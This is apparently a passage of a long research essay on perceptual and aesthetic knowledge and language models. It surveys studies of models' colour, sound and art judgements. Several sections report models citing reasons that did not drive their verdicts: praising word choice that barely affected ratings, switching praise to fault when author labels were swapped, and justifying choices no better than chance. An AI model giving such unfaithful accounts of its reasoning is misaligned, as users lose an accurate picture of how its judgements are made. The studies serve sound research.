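Wilfrid Sellars attacked the "myth of the given", the idea that bare sensation could justify a belief without concepts. John McDowell developed the criticism, arguing that people's conceptual capacities are already at work in perception. Atiq replies that a thing can be valuable for its own sake even if it has that value only under certain conditions. Perhaps a painting's beauty has value only because there are people to enjoy it, yet what they value is the painting, not the existence of an audience. Similarly, awareness of pain may count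 as knowledge only in someone who can think about the pain, but the awareness can still be what has the value. This is a fair answer to the charge that he believes in the myth, though he concedes that the sensation depends on thought to count as knowledge.

Sellars's objection is that sensation cannot justify a belief without concepts. This does not imply that concepts alone can justify one, so the objection does not show that sensation is unimportant for a language model. If Sellars and McDowell are right, fitting a text-trained system with damage sensors would not by itself give it reasons to think that damage is bad. Its fluency with the word "pain" would not supply the missing experience either.

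Farkas (2019), in *Objectual knowledge*, doubts that knowing things is a single kind of knowledge. She argues that knowing a friend, a city, one's rights and the agony of defeat are different relations. She can see a woman at the next table in a café, or a city from a train, without knowing either. She suggests that much of what seems special about experience could be explained if experience is the only *basis* for knowing certain truths. She thinks that direct awareness of one's experiences is the most promising candidate for a separate kind of knowledge, but that its defenders would have to show what it has in common with knowing truths and knowing how to do things.

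One proposal is that knowledge is an achievement that deserves credit, but nobody deserves credit for feeling a headache. Atiq answers that knowledge, like pleasure, is just as valuable when nobody has worked for it. He also points out that people seem to love both truth and the use of their senses for their own sake, which is some evidence that the two are valuable in the same way. He admits that this part of his case is "breezy". If Farkas is right, a text-trained system lacks either a set of truths or something valuable that is not knowledge.

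### Concern for other people

Atiq also uses his view to explain callousness. Many writers have thought that someone unmoved by other people's suffering must be missing something about the world, but it is hard to say what, since he may know every fact about suffering that a book could teach him. Atiq answers that the callous person is not acquainted with the suffering itself. He counts a felt aversion to pain as part of suffering, along with the pain, so anyone acquainted with another person's suffering would feel the aversion and want the pain to stop. If acquaintance is knowledge, ignorance can always help to explain callousness.

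One could object that this person would merely want her own pain to stop. Atiq, in *Knowledge by Acquaintance & Impartial Virtue*, argues that it would be the very same pain as the other person's. Nothing in the feel of a headache marks it as one particular person's, so two people who shared part of a brain could share a headache, and each would feel it as her own. He discusses Krista and Tatiana, conjoined twins with a band of neural tissue connecting their brains. After a fall while sledging, Krista said she felt her sister's pain but it did not hurt her. This looks like awareness of a pain without aversion to it, although their mother says both girls eventually cried. Atiq suspects that the connection carried only part of the feeling, but is not sure what to make of the case.

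Kind people are not acquainted with others' suffering either. Atiq suggests that they approximate acquaintance through empathy, by feeling a similar distress of their own. On this account, a person who helps when she could have distracted herself or taken an "anti-empathy pill" shows intellectual courage, because she does not turn away from something that is hard to know. This makes the helper sound too interested in her own knowledge. Somebody who relieved suffering only to keep a clear view of it would be rather like the man who rescues the child for a reward. Atiq grants that people ordinarily keep attending to suffering out of care and respect for the sufferer, and says that their motives are probably complex.

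On this account, a text-trained system without feelings is further from knowing others' suffering than a callous person, who has at least felt pain. But the system wouldn't necessarily treat people callously. Atiq says that acquaintance with another's suffering is clearly not required for showing some concern. Developers can train a system to offer help whether or not it has this acquaintance.

### Two preludes and a friend

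A headache convinces the person who has it that pain is bad, but hearing the qualities that critics cite in a piece of music less reliably convinces a listener that the piece is good. Dammann and Schellekens, in *On the Moral Psychology and Normative Force of Aesthetic Reasons*, imagine a listener, A, who considers Chopin's Prelude in E minor a masterpiece. She tells B how the melody grows out of the descending harmonies, how economical the two-part form is, and how the intensity builds to a final outburst. B, who knows about music and shares many of A's tastes, hears everything A describes and still finds the piece boring. B then plays the Prelude in B minor, shows that it has the same qualities, and argues that A must call it a masterpiece too, but A finds it boring.

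Dammann and Schellekens conclude that a quality convinces someone as a reason if and only if she already accepts the judgement it is meant to support. A hears the intensity of the E minor Prelude as a merit because she thinks well of the piece. The example does not support so strong a conclusion. It shows that A's reasons do not compel B, but a reason can count for something without being decisive. B might think slightly better of the prelude for its economy while still finding it dull.

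A model that had only a list of the qualities would have trouble judging between the two preludes, because the same list fits both. It might well have read that the E minor Prelude is a masterpiece, and would then treat A's list as support for a verdict it already had.

Nobody can tell someone who doesn't care for a certain kind of pudding that she ought to enjoy an excellent one. Yet people quite often say that they ought to like a famous piece of music but don't. Dammann and Schellekens attribute this to the listener's culture, which values the piece highly and so makes her feel she should make an effort.

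Dammann and Schellekens find a closer parallel in friendship, drawing on an essay by the philosopher Ted Cohen. Suppose a man says he likes a friend because she is generous with her time, then remembers an equally generous colleague whom he cannot stand. He adds that his friend never mentions what she has done for people, but somebody he dislikes could be like that too. If he keeps refining the description until it fits only her, it is no longer a reason, since a reason must be able to apply to more than one case. They still think his search is worthwhile, because people deepen a friendship by looking for things to like in the friend.

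Reasons like these don't make strangers into friends either. If someone introduces Jane to John as a fine pianist who loves New Wave cinema, those facts are unlikely to do much to make him her friend. It matters more that John likes the person introducing them and is therefore well disposed to Jane from the start. Similarly, B may come to love the E minor Prelude if she sees her own good as bound up with a culture that loves it. This plausibly explains why B might listen again. It is less clear that it gives her a reason to think the prelude is good, rather than a reason to hope that she will come to think so.

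### What a letter can say about kindness

A reference letter is partly an introduction, so a committee that respects the supervisor may be well disposed to her candidate before reading about the evenings. But the committee is choosing a manager and doesn't need to like the candidate. Her generosity counts in her favour because junior staff need someone who will teach them, so the committee should give an equally generous rival the same credit, whereas the man in the example doesn't owe his irritating colleague friendship. The circularity that Dammann and Schellekens describe is a greater problem when a referee calls the candidate a delight to have around, because the next person to meet her may find her tiring.

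Suppose the supervisor also calls the candidate kind. She can describe how the candidate helped the two juniors, what the candidate gave up to do it, and how the juniors took the help. Their reaction matters because someone can teach people for a month and make them feel stupid throughout. The candidate's manner, such as how she answers a foolish question, is harder to convey, and the committee learns only about the episodes the supervisor chose.

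A colleague who works with the candidate sees what she does on the other days, and so has more and better evidence, but further letters, especially from the juniors, would narrow the gap. Knowing her also involves a relationship, which letters cannot provide. Farkas adopts Matthew Benton's proposal that one person knows another only if they have had dealings in which each treats the other as a "you", sharing some thoughts or feelings and attending to the other's. She argues that this attitude is social or emotional, similar to the care between friends but less demanding, and so falls outside the kind of knowledge that epistemologists study. If she is right, the committee could lack this attitude towards the candidate and still know that she is kind.

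Farkas doubts that a subject with highly developed cognitive capacities but very deficient social and emotional ones could get to know another person as people do. She challenges anyone who thinks purely cognitive systems could know each other to say what they would have beyond knowledge of truths. By this standard, a language model with no social or emotional capacities might exchange messages with the candidate for a year and learn a great deal about her without getting to know her.

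Iris Murdoch, whose view Dammann and Schellekens take up, would tie the knowledge more closely to the relationship. She holds that people see others as they really are only when they look with love and justice. If so, anyone who does not care about the candidate may miss some truths about her kindness. But affection also makes people overlook faults, so a committee would be unwise to trust a referee more just because the referee adores the candidate.

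The colleague and the committee both judge her generosity from her conduct, whether seen or reported, so the difference between them is not acquaintance in Atiq's sense. Some other personal qualities, such as charm and warmth, are harder to report because they depend heavily on voice and face, and a referee can do little more than assert them.

Kindness depends less directly on sensation. The candidate's help was kind partly because it spared two people worry and embarrassment. A text-trained model can learn from the letter that the help spared them these feelings, and from other writing that people mind having them. If Atiq's account of pain also applies to worry and embarrassment, the model has only other people's word that these feelings are bad, as the medical student does for pain. That need not make the model worse at picking out the kind candidate.

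## What models learn about sensory and aesthetic qualities, 2021 to 2026

A model trained only on text learns how things look, sound and feel from people's descriptions, so what it can learn depends on how much those descriptions convey. Researchers have tried to measure this, and colour was a convenient place to start because psychologists already had a good map of how colours look to people.

### Colours and sounds from text

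Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used CIELAB, a map that places each colour by its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. The further apart two colours are on the map, the more different they look. Fifty-one people had named each of 330 colour samples, and the researchers used their answers to place the 18 most common colour words on the map. They then put the same words into hundreds of simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and recorded the network activity each word produced in three text-only models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA.

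In BERT and ELECTRA, two colour words tended to produce more similar activity when the colours themselves looked more alike, as violet and purple do compared with violet and olive. This suggests that text carries some information about how colours look. The match was loose, with the best layers of both models reaching about 0.25 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical ranking. A second test gave a stronger result. The researchers fitted a linear formula to predict a colour's coordinates from the network's activity, and fitted another to randomly shuffled coordinates. The first explained more of the variation than the second, by 76 percentage points for BERT and 78 for ELECTRA.

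Much of this information is available from simple patterns in how people use words. Counts of which words occur near each other did almost as well on the second test, at 70 to 72 points. Someone who knew nothing about colour could discover that violet is close to purple by noticing that people use the two words in similar contexts.

*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar two things were, on a scale from 0 to 1, from written labels such as the colour codes #FF0000 and #A020F0. Each prompt included three ratings from people as examples. The researchers averaged ten answers for each pair and correlated the averages with people's judgements. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell exactly in step, and 0 would mean no such relation. For the two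 new sets of human ratings, they also compared one half of the participants with the other.

| What the models compared | Best correlation with people | One half of the people with the other |
|---|---|---|
| 25 musical tones | 0.92 (GPT-4) | 0.90 |
| 14 colours | 0.89 (GPT-4) | – |
| 8 levels of loudness | 0.89 (GPT-3.5) | – |
| 16 recorded consonants | 0.57 (GPT-4) | 0.46 |
| 10 tastes | 0.54 (GPT-3.5) | – |
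| 12 musical instruments | 0.42 (GPT-3.5) | – |

The models did best on qualities that numbers can describe. A colour code states amounts of red, green and blue light, tones have frequencies, and loudness has decibels, so a model that had absorbed some physics and music theory could work out much of the answer. Asked to explain its ratings of tones, GPT-4 mentioned octaves and frequency ratios. There is no such scale for the difference between an oboe and a trumpet, so the models presumably had to rely on how people describe the instruments. The grace of a line is more like the sound of an oboe in this respect, so the models' score for it would probably be closer to 0.42 than to 0.92.

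The answers also depended on the language of the question. Russian has separate words for darker and lighter blue. When GPT-4 had to choose from a list of Russian colour names, it used both words roughly as Russian speakers do, although the codes were the same as in the English test. It had learned how speakers of a language divide up the colours. A model could presumably learn in the same way how reviewers use "graceful".

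Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, found a clearer limit in how models rate sensory and bodily qualities. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rated about 4,442 words on 18 scales, and the researchers compared the ratings with two large surveys of people. Seven scales covered qualities such as how exciting a thing is, six covered the senses (for instance, how much people experience a flower by smelling it), and five covered actions with parts of the body. For each model and scale, the researchers tested whether the model's ratings were less similar to an individual person's than another person's were. In 16 of the 28 comparisons on the first seven scales, they found no evidence that the model's ratings were less similar. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for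 bodily action, and all six involved GPT-4.

GPT-4's training on images may partly explain its better results, since GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone. Xu and colleagues report that the models with visual training came closer to people on visual scales. But Gemini also learned from images, and it fell short of the human level on every sensory scale. Marjieh and colleagues had found that GPT-4 beat the average of the other models by 0.15 for colours and by 0.16 for tones and tastes, where pictures should be little help. They attributed the improvement to richer training on text. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome such models as a way to separate what people learn through language from what they learn through the senses. That seems right in principle, but these models differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate what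 the images contributed.

The shortfall on sensory words may be fairly easy to fix. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which further training on some of the human ratings considerably improved models' judgements of sensory strength. But the ratings are still human testimony, so this fix would not satisfy anyone who thinks a judge needs first-hand experience.

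### People blind from birth

People who have never seen colours also learn about them partly from what others say. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with limited vision understood colour words much as sighted people do, and Marjieh and colleagues think their own results support such findings. But in 2019 Kim, Elli and Bedny compared what blind and sighted people know about how animals look, and found that the two groups agreed fairly well about shape and texture but least about colour.

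These findings are compatible, because someone can know that orange lies between red and yellow without knowing which animals are orange. Similarly, a model may have learned that grace is close to delicacy and far from clumsiness but still be unable to identify which river banks are graceful.

The studies of blind people are good evidence that a thinker can learn a lot about a quality without perceiving it, but they are weaker evidence about language models. Blind people have touch, hearing and internal sensations, and Xu and colleagues point out that what people learn through these correlates with visual knowledge. Somebody who has run a hand along a smooth curve or danced to a slow tune has some first-hand experience to draw on in understanding the word "graceful", while a text-only model has none.

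### What models mention when nobody asks

A system can have information about a quality without using it. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models for this, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In their first experiment, the models listed four properties, situations or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds (sensation and movement, inner states and emotion, social life, and verbal association) and compared the mix for each noun with the mix in people's answers.

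Someone asked about art might mention a colourful painting or a feeling of awe. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer emotions. No model correlated with people above about 0.37, whereas the researchers estimate that two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. The human data came from a study of German nouns and the models worked from English translations, which may have lowered the scores a little. But a second experiment, with different words and a different way of sorting the answers, gave a similar result, 0.33 against 0.91.

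The models did far better when asked to rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly each word relates to colour, touch or emotion. The best model reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89, and on this task larger models did do better. The models therefore had much of the relevant information, but it influenced their free answers less than it influences people's, or differently.

Chlapanis and colleagues also looked inside models from Google's Gemma family. They found patterns of activity that track sensory or social content. When they artificially strengthened one of these patterns, the model listed more properties of that kind. The information can therefore affect what a model writes, at least when it is amplified.

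The wording of a user's question therefore matters. Asking whether the elegy for the dog is sentimental prompts the model to use what it has learned about sentimentality. If the user asks only whether the poem is good, that information may not influence the verdict, even if the word "sentimental" appears in the explanation.

### Beauty ratings and the body

*Interoceptive Divergence in Aesthetic Evaluation and Implications for Human-AI Alignment* (Abe, Daikoku and Kuniyoshi, 2026) compared people's and models' responses to photographs. The human responses came from an earlier experiment in which 511 people each looked at 18 of 347 photographs. They rated each photograph's beauty from 1 to 9, picked the three emotions they felt most strongly, and clicked on a picture of a body to show where they felt something. Abe and colleagues put similar questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini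 2.0 Flash, which were among the leading models in June 2025.

The models' average beauty ratings rose almost one for one with people's, but were higher by a roughly constant amount. The best-fitting line is *y* = 0.97*x* + 1.36, where *x* is the average human rating and *y* is the average model rating, so a photograph that people rated 5 would get about 6.2 from the models.

On average, a model's rating was also closer to a given person's rating than another person's was. This is less impressive than it sounds, because individual ratings scatter on both sides of the average, so a rating near the average tends to be closer to individual ratings than they are to one another. The human average was even closer to individual ratings than the model's rating was.

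The models and the people looking at the photographs linked beauty to emotions in fairly similar ways. For both, beauty was associated positively with joy and satisfaction and negatively with disgust and disappointment. All three models also linked beauty strongly with awe, but the people did not. Abe and colleagues suggest that people tend to associate awe with fear or anxiety, and that the models may reflect what writers on aesthetics say about awe.

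The models' answers about bodily sensations hardly matched what people felt. The more beautiful people found a photograph, the more they felt in the upper abdomen, the only part of the body with a significant link to beauty. Most of the models' answers lacked this link and instead described less sensation in the hands and feet for beautiful photographs.

Abe and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because the models have no human-like body with internal organs to learn from. They argue that reading may not make up for this, because people find their internal sensations hard to notice and describe, so even a vast amount of text is unlikely to capture them fully. They say the method may also have contributed, because the models had no body map to click on and instead gave a number for each of seven parts of the body. They mention training as another possible cause, because the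 principles that Anthropic published for its Claude models include avoiding answers that imply having a body or feelings. (Such training might also help to explain why the models in Chlapanis and colleagues' experiments mentioned so few emotions.) But training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that GPT-4o gave words higher ratings than people did for sensations inside the body, although rating a word is a different task from reporting one's own sensations.

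The mismatch suggests that the models arrived at similar beauty ratings without anything like the human bodily response. It isn't an error about beauty, because a system without an abdomen has no sensations there to report. Gorodeisky and Marcus, who identify aesthetic judgement with feeling, would say that the models had predicted people's judgements without making any. The matching emotion ratings wouldn't change their minds, since a model can learn from reviews that joy goes with beauty whether or not it feels joy.

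### Judging pictures

Rating photographs is a fairly easy test of taste, since most people could guess that others will prefer a lake to a car park. The Visual Aesthetic Sensitivity Test, which psychologists published in 1979, is more like Hume's story of the hogshead. It consists of 50 pairs of abstract designs. Its makers deliberately put faults into one design of each pair, and the person taking the test has to pick the better one.

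Yao and Qiu, in *Do Multimodal Large Language Models Have Good Taste?*, gave this test to five small open models, each with at most about 8 billion weights, and worded the question in five ways. Of 1,250 answers, 1,180 contained a clear choice, and 49.5% of those choices were correct, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The best model scored 54.2%. In the original study, adults averaged about 70% and children about 60%. All five wordings told the models to justify their choice, so they were giving reasons for choices that were no better than chance overall. Yao and Qiu did not test larger models, so their results provide little evidence about how those would perform.

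Jiang and Chen (2025), in *Multimodal LLMs Can Reason about Aesthetics in Zero-Shot*, got better results from larger models on a different task. The pictures came from ten programs that repaint an image in a given style. Eighteen people with a general knowledge of fine art, whom the researchers call experts, compared the pictures in pairs and chose the better one, making 80,000 choices in all. The researchers turned these choices into a ranking with a method similar to the one used for chess ratings. They assumed that picture *i* beats picture *j* with probability Qᵢ/(Qᵢ + Qⱼ), where Q stands for how good each picture is, and looked for the values of Q that best fit the data.

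The models made choices of the same kind. Sometimes they named the winner directly, and sometimes they first reasoned "step by step". In a third method, which Jiang and Chen call ArtCoT, the model describes the required content and style and both pictures before evaluating the pictures as a critic would. The table gives the correlation between the models' ranking of the ten programs and the experts'. Random guessing scored 0.06.

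| Model | Winner only | Step by step | ArtCoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.74 |

Ordinary step-by-step reasoning helped two of the models slightly on this measure and did the third a lot of harm, and averaged over all their measures it lowered agreement. Jiang and Chen blame what they call hallucinated feelings. Without the special method, the models often used verbs such as "feels" and offered interpretations with nothing to support them. (A follower of Kant need not mind this, since a machine's talk of feeling is not evidence that it feels anything.)

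The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The readers who looked for these faults examined only cases where the model disagreed with the experts, so the study does not show how common the faults were when the model agreed with them. ArtCoT also directs a model's attention to style and technique. The experts knew which style each program was supposed to produce, so they were probably looking at the same things, and that alone could have made the rankings more similar.

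The experts did not agree especially well with one another. Their choices fitted a single ranking at only 0.17 on a measure where 0.2 or more generally counts as good. The figure rose to 0.31 after Jiang and Chen removed about a third of the data, which consisted of pairs that split the experts almost evenly and tasks in which preferences were circular. So the models' choices matched a filtered set of expert preferences. Filtering may be the only way to get a stable ranking, but it leaves out the hard cases, where a critic's reasons matter most.

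A model can also write criticism that readers mistake for an expert's. In *Assessing LLMs in Art Contexts*, Arita, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o notes on 15 schools of criticism and a summary of Noël Carroll's framework, in which a critic describes, classifies and interprets a work in order to evaluate it. They chose five paintings that GPT-4o had failed to identify, to keep it from repeating published criticism. But one was Goya's *The Family of Carlos IV*, and a model may have learned from what people wrote about such a famous picture even if it cannot name it.

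Sixty visitors to a science event read two critiques of each painting, one by the model and one by a human critic, and tried to pick the human's. They were right 51.4% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. For the Goya, both critiques were a single line. The human one, often attributed to Théophile Gautier, called it "a picture of the corner grocer who has just won the lottery", and most visitors took this for a machine's mistake. Excluding that pair, they were right 56.3% of the time.

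The comparison favoured the model. Arita and colleagues discarded drafts with obvious factual errors. They also used GPT-4o to rewrite the experts' longer texts in a standard three-paragraph form and remove whatever a viewer could not infer from the picture. More importantly, the visitors had to say only who wrote a critique, not whether it was right. A critic who wrote fluently could praise the graceful line in an insipid picture and still pass this test easily.

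### From agreement to basis

Apart from the test of authorship and the one with deliberate faults, these studies mostly measure models' agreement with people. Agreement can show that a model's verdicts carry information about a quality, but not that the model bases its verdicts on that quality.

Suppose visitors to a gallery look at 100 paintings and call 50 of them good because they are graceful. Forty-five of the graceful paintings have gilt frames, and so do five of the others. A model that responds only to gilt will call 50 paintings good. Its verdicts will match the visitors' on 90 of the 100, and so will predict with 90% accuracy whether a painting is graceful. If the model writes "it is good because it is graceful" about each painting it calls good, the painting will be graceful nine times out of ten, even though the verdict was based only on the frame.

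Average ratings are especially prone to this problem. Averaging removes much of the difference between individuals and keeps what they share. That may include a response to beauty, but it surely also includes a liking for lakes and sunsets. A model that has learned what most people like to look at can predict the average well without detecting what makes one photograph of a lake better than another.

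The features that best predict a verdict may not be the reasons for it. Abe and colleagues used people's ratings of each photograph's features to predict how beautiful people and models judged it to be. For both, the best predictors were how much people liked the content and how willing they were to share the photograph, ahead of composition, light and colour. But people are presumably willing to share a photograph partly because they find it beautiful, which would make their willingness partly a result of the verdict rather than a reason for it.

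Changing the images gives better evidence. When Jiang and Chen halved the resolution, the correlation with the experts' ranking fell from 0.74 to 0.63, and at a quarter of the resolution it fell to 0.50. The models' choices therefore depended partly on fine detail, perhaps including brushstrokes, and not only on the pictures' subjects. But lowering the resolution degrades many features at once, so the result does not show which of them mattered.

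To find out whether a verdict on the river landscape depends on the grace of the far bank, an experimenter would have to spoil the line of that bank and leave the greys, the frame and the painter's name unchanged. Changing something that ought to make no difference, such as the frame or the painter's name, would also help.

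## Whether verdicts on art and writing depend on the qualities cited, 2025 to 2026

In the simplest kind of dependence test, an experimenter changes or removes the quality a model cited as a reason and sees whether the verdict changes. This is easier to do with poems than with paintings. To test whether a model's praise for a poem depends on a particular line, the experimenter can delete the line and ask again.

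### Cutting the line a model praised

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model marks each of 40 poems out of ten and quotes one line from each as the reason for its mark. The experimenter cuts that line from every poem and has the model mark what remains in a fresh conversation. The mark falls for 9 poems. The experimenter then goes back to the original poems and cuts a different line of similar length from each, one that the model did not mention, and the mark falls for 8. The first result is therefore little evidence that the quoted lines mattered more to the marks than other lines did.

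Cutting almost any line lowers the mark for about a fifth of the poems, perhaps because the gap spoils a rhyme or because the model's marks vary a little from one run to the next. Cutting the praised line lowers the mark for only one more poem in 40. If the verdict had been based on that line, cutting it should have lowered the mark much more often than cutting another line. A result of 31 poems against 8 would have supported the model's stated reason.

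The praised lines may have mattered in some poems despite the result of nine against eight. By the usual statistical standard, a sample this small could hide a real effect in as many as eight of the poems. A poem may also have two lines with the same merit, so the merit remains when one is cut. The same problem arises with a fault in the elegy for the dog, because cutting its most sentimental line would leave several others. Whole-number marks may also be too coarse to show a small loss in quality. The experimenter could cut both lines that share a merit, or have the model compare the two versions of the poem side by side.

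Even a result of 31 against 8 would show only that the verdict depended on the line, not that it depended on the quality the model found there. If the model called the line graceful, it might still have been responding to a rare word in it. To check, the experimenter could write a graceful replacement without the rare word and a clumsy replacement that keeps it. If the marks stay high with the graceful replacement and drop with the clumsy one, that would be some evidence for the model's explanation.

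### Famous prose with something taken out

In *What is Good?*, Moëll (2026) ran a test of this kind on prose. The main model was DeepSeek R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. It first rated 30 texts, ranging from the openings of novels by Toni Morrison and Virginia Woolf to anonymous forum posts, and its reasoning included praise for their craft, voice and vocabulary. Moëll then took five well-known passages, weakened one feature at a time, and had the model rate the results on the same ten-point scale in five runs.

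Simplifying a passage's vocabulary lowered its rating by 0.41 points on average, give or take 0.46. Simplifying the structure lowered it by 2.8 points, and replacing the author's voice with a generic one lowered it by 2.3. A smaller comparison with another model, QwQ, showed broadly the same pattern. The models' praise for an author's word choice was therefore a poor guide to what their ratings depended on.

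The edits may not have been equally large, though. Moëll measured the literary texts at a school grade reading level of 7.2, compared with 12.2 for the news articles. An editor can't do much to simplify words that are already simple, so the small loss may partly reflect a small change. The edits probably overlapped as well. Making all of them at once lowered the score by 5.6 points, less than the sum of the separate losses, and flattening Woolf's sentences would probably damage her voice too.

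The study also shows that looking only at which features go with high ratings can be misleading. When the model rated the 30 texts on separate qualities, voice distinguished the best texts from the worst less than any other quality did, by 3.1 points compared with 5.2 for craft, because even a forum post can have a voice of its own. Removing voice still lowered the overall verdict considerably, though these figures alone might have suggested that it hardly mattered.

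The loss from the generic voice depended on the author. It was 5.7 points for Woolf and only 0.4 for George Orwell. This fits Sibley's view that a feature could make one work good and do little for another, and a human critic might well have predicted it.

The model may have been giving marks for reputation, which would explain some of these losses. In 6 of the 30 cases, it named the author or the work while reasoning about the text. Moëll wrote five new passages in the styles of famous novelists, and these averaged 7.8, compared with 9.3 for the originals. But the imitations are surely worse than the originals, as Moëll concedes, so the gap does not isolate the effect of recognition.

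Moëll also argues that a model that merely recognised famous passages would still have given the weakened versions high marks. That doesn't quite follow, because a passage of Woolf without her voice is harder to recognise as hers. The model may have given it lower marks partly because it no longer recognised the author. A new poem by an unknown writer, such as the dog's elegy, would be a better test.

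### The right answer for the right visual reason

*AesCanvas* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether multimodal models could tell if a picture suited a particular use. In one case, a user wants a poster for the Chinese Mid-Autumn Festival and has found an attractive picture of two figures drinking tea under a full moon. The figures come from a Japanese series and the room is Japanese, so the expected answer is that it doesn't suit the poster. In another case, someone has rejected a picture of two fishermen hauling a net in a tilting boat on rough water for a poster about teamwork, because it looks dangerous. The picture is suitable, since the danger makes the fishermen's cooperation easier to see.

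These verdicts concern fitness for a purpose, so they are more like the laboratory's choice of a manager than a judgement of the river landscape's grace. Their great advantage for an experimenter is that reviewers had settled in advance the right answer in each case and the visible detail that decided it.

Claude Opus 5 gave the right answer in 91.7% of the 301 cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 85.7% and GPT-5.2 in 71.4%. Four smaller models trained specifically to assess the aesthetics of pictures all scored below 30%. Random guessing would have scored higher, since nearly all the cases had two options. These four models approved far too often, answering yes in 59% to 77% of the two-option cases, although yes was right in only 38%.

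Hu and colleagues then asked whether correct answers rested on the right detail. Two people read the explanations five models gave for 100 of the cases. An answer counted as grounded if it was correct, identified the decisive detail or a reasonable equivalent, and properly connected that detail to the proposed use.

| Model | Correct, out of 100 | Correct, grounded and properly linked, out of 100 |
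|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83 | 79 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65 | 55 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 42 | 31 |
| ArtQuant (specialist) | 27 | 0 |
| ArtiMuse (specialist) | 21 | 3 |

ArtiMuse therefore had a good explanation for one in seven of its correct answers, and Gemini for nineteen in twenty. ArtiMuse's low figure is more informative than ArtQuant's zero, because ArtiMuse always gave an explanation, usually a fluent one, while ArtQuant sometimes gave none. In one case ArtQuant's reply began "A Serene Moment in a Chinese Landscape", and the scoring program counted the first word as a choice of option A. Claude Opus 5, the best model on the full set, was not among the five.

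This audit assessed what the models wrote, so a model that chose its answer for another reason and then mentioned the decisive detail would have received full credit. Hu and colleagues therefore ran a dependence test. In 36 cases where the right answer was no, they used an image generator to replace the unsuitable detail, changing the rest of the picture as little as possible. Each edit changed the right answer to yes. One edit replaced Japanese clothes and tea things with Chinese robes, a Chinese tea set, mooncakes and a palace lantern.

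GPT-5.2 changed its answer from no to yes, the right direction, for 13 of the 36 pictures, and from yes to no for two. Qwen3.7-Plus made 11 changes in the right direction and one in the wrong direction, and Gemini made 10 and one. ArtQuant made three in the right direction and two in the wrong direction, which is hardly distinguishable from noise. ArtiMuse made six changes, all in the right direction, but it approved 64 of the 72 pictures, which left little room for its answers to change.

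Gemini's result is the most interesting because its explanations had been so good. It correctly rejected 31 of the 36 original pictures, but it still rejected 21 of those 31 after the detail that made them unsuitable was removed. If its verdicts had rested only on that detail, it should have approved them.

Some of the models' explanations suggest why this can happen. Hu and colleagues found responses that repeated the well-known story behind a picture even though the edit had removed the part of the scene that showed it. Such a verdict rests on recognising the picture, and DeepSeek R1's high marks for Woolf may also have rested on recognition. But Gemini may also have found something else wrong with the edited pictures, perhaps with good reason, and it said no too often throughout the benchmark. Further edits that changed only irrelevant details would help separate these explanations, as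 cutting the unpraised line does for the 40 poems.

In another test, the models answered questions about 100 cases from a neutral written description instead of the picture. Gemini got 86 right either way. Qwen3.7-Plus got 52 right from the picture and 78 from the description. With neither the picture nor the description, none of the three general models did better than always answering no. For this sort of verdict, a good neutral description may be at least as useful to a model as the picture.

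That is less of a problem for the Acquaintance Principle than it may seem. A writer can mention a robe or a wine glass without judging the picture, and the reader can work out the rest. But as Sibley argued, no neutral description of the far bank would let the reader work out that it is graceful.

### Changing only the author

The other way to test a verdict is to change something that should not affect it. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, changed the author's identity. They used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which tells one trivial story, about a quarrel on a bus, in 99 styles. They took 30 of these in Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each.

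The readers, 556 people and 13 language models, saw the two versions of an exercise together and chose the one that better matched a named style, such as Cockney or science fiction. Some pairs had no authors' names, some had the correct names, and some had the names swapped, so that GPT-4's version was labelled as the human one. The table gives the percentage of choices that went to GPT-4's version.

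| Readers | No labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels | Shift from correct to reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |

The texts were the same throughout, so the labels caused the shift. Haverals and Martin also report the shift as Cohen's *h*, a measure of the difference between two proportions, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 is large. It was 0.28 for people and 0.70 for models. All 13 models shifted more than people did, with values from 0.40 to 1.50.

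The plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" had much the same effect on the models, so Queneau's fame does not explain the shift. In a further experiment, 14 models judged versions by all 14, and the shift was 25.8 points, so nothing peculiar to GPT-4's writing explains it either.

The models also had to give reasons, and these changed with the labels. Wright's Cockney version spells nearly every word as a Cockney might pronounce it, while GPT-4's relies on slang in more or less standard spelling. With correct labels, the models chose GPT-4's version in 9 of 39 runs, and praised Wright's spelling for its commitment to the accent. With the labels reversed, they chose GPT-4's version in 35 of 39, and Claude Sonnet 4 called Wright's text "nearly incomprehensible". The spelling was the same in both conditions, so it can't explain why the verdict changed. The label seems to have decided,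 or at least strongly influenced, which version the models judged better, and they then cited the spelling as a merit or a fault to match. Dammann and Schellekens had made a similar claim about the listener who hears a prelude's intensity as a merit because she already admires the prelude.

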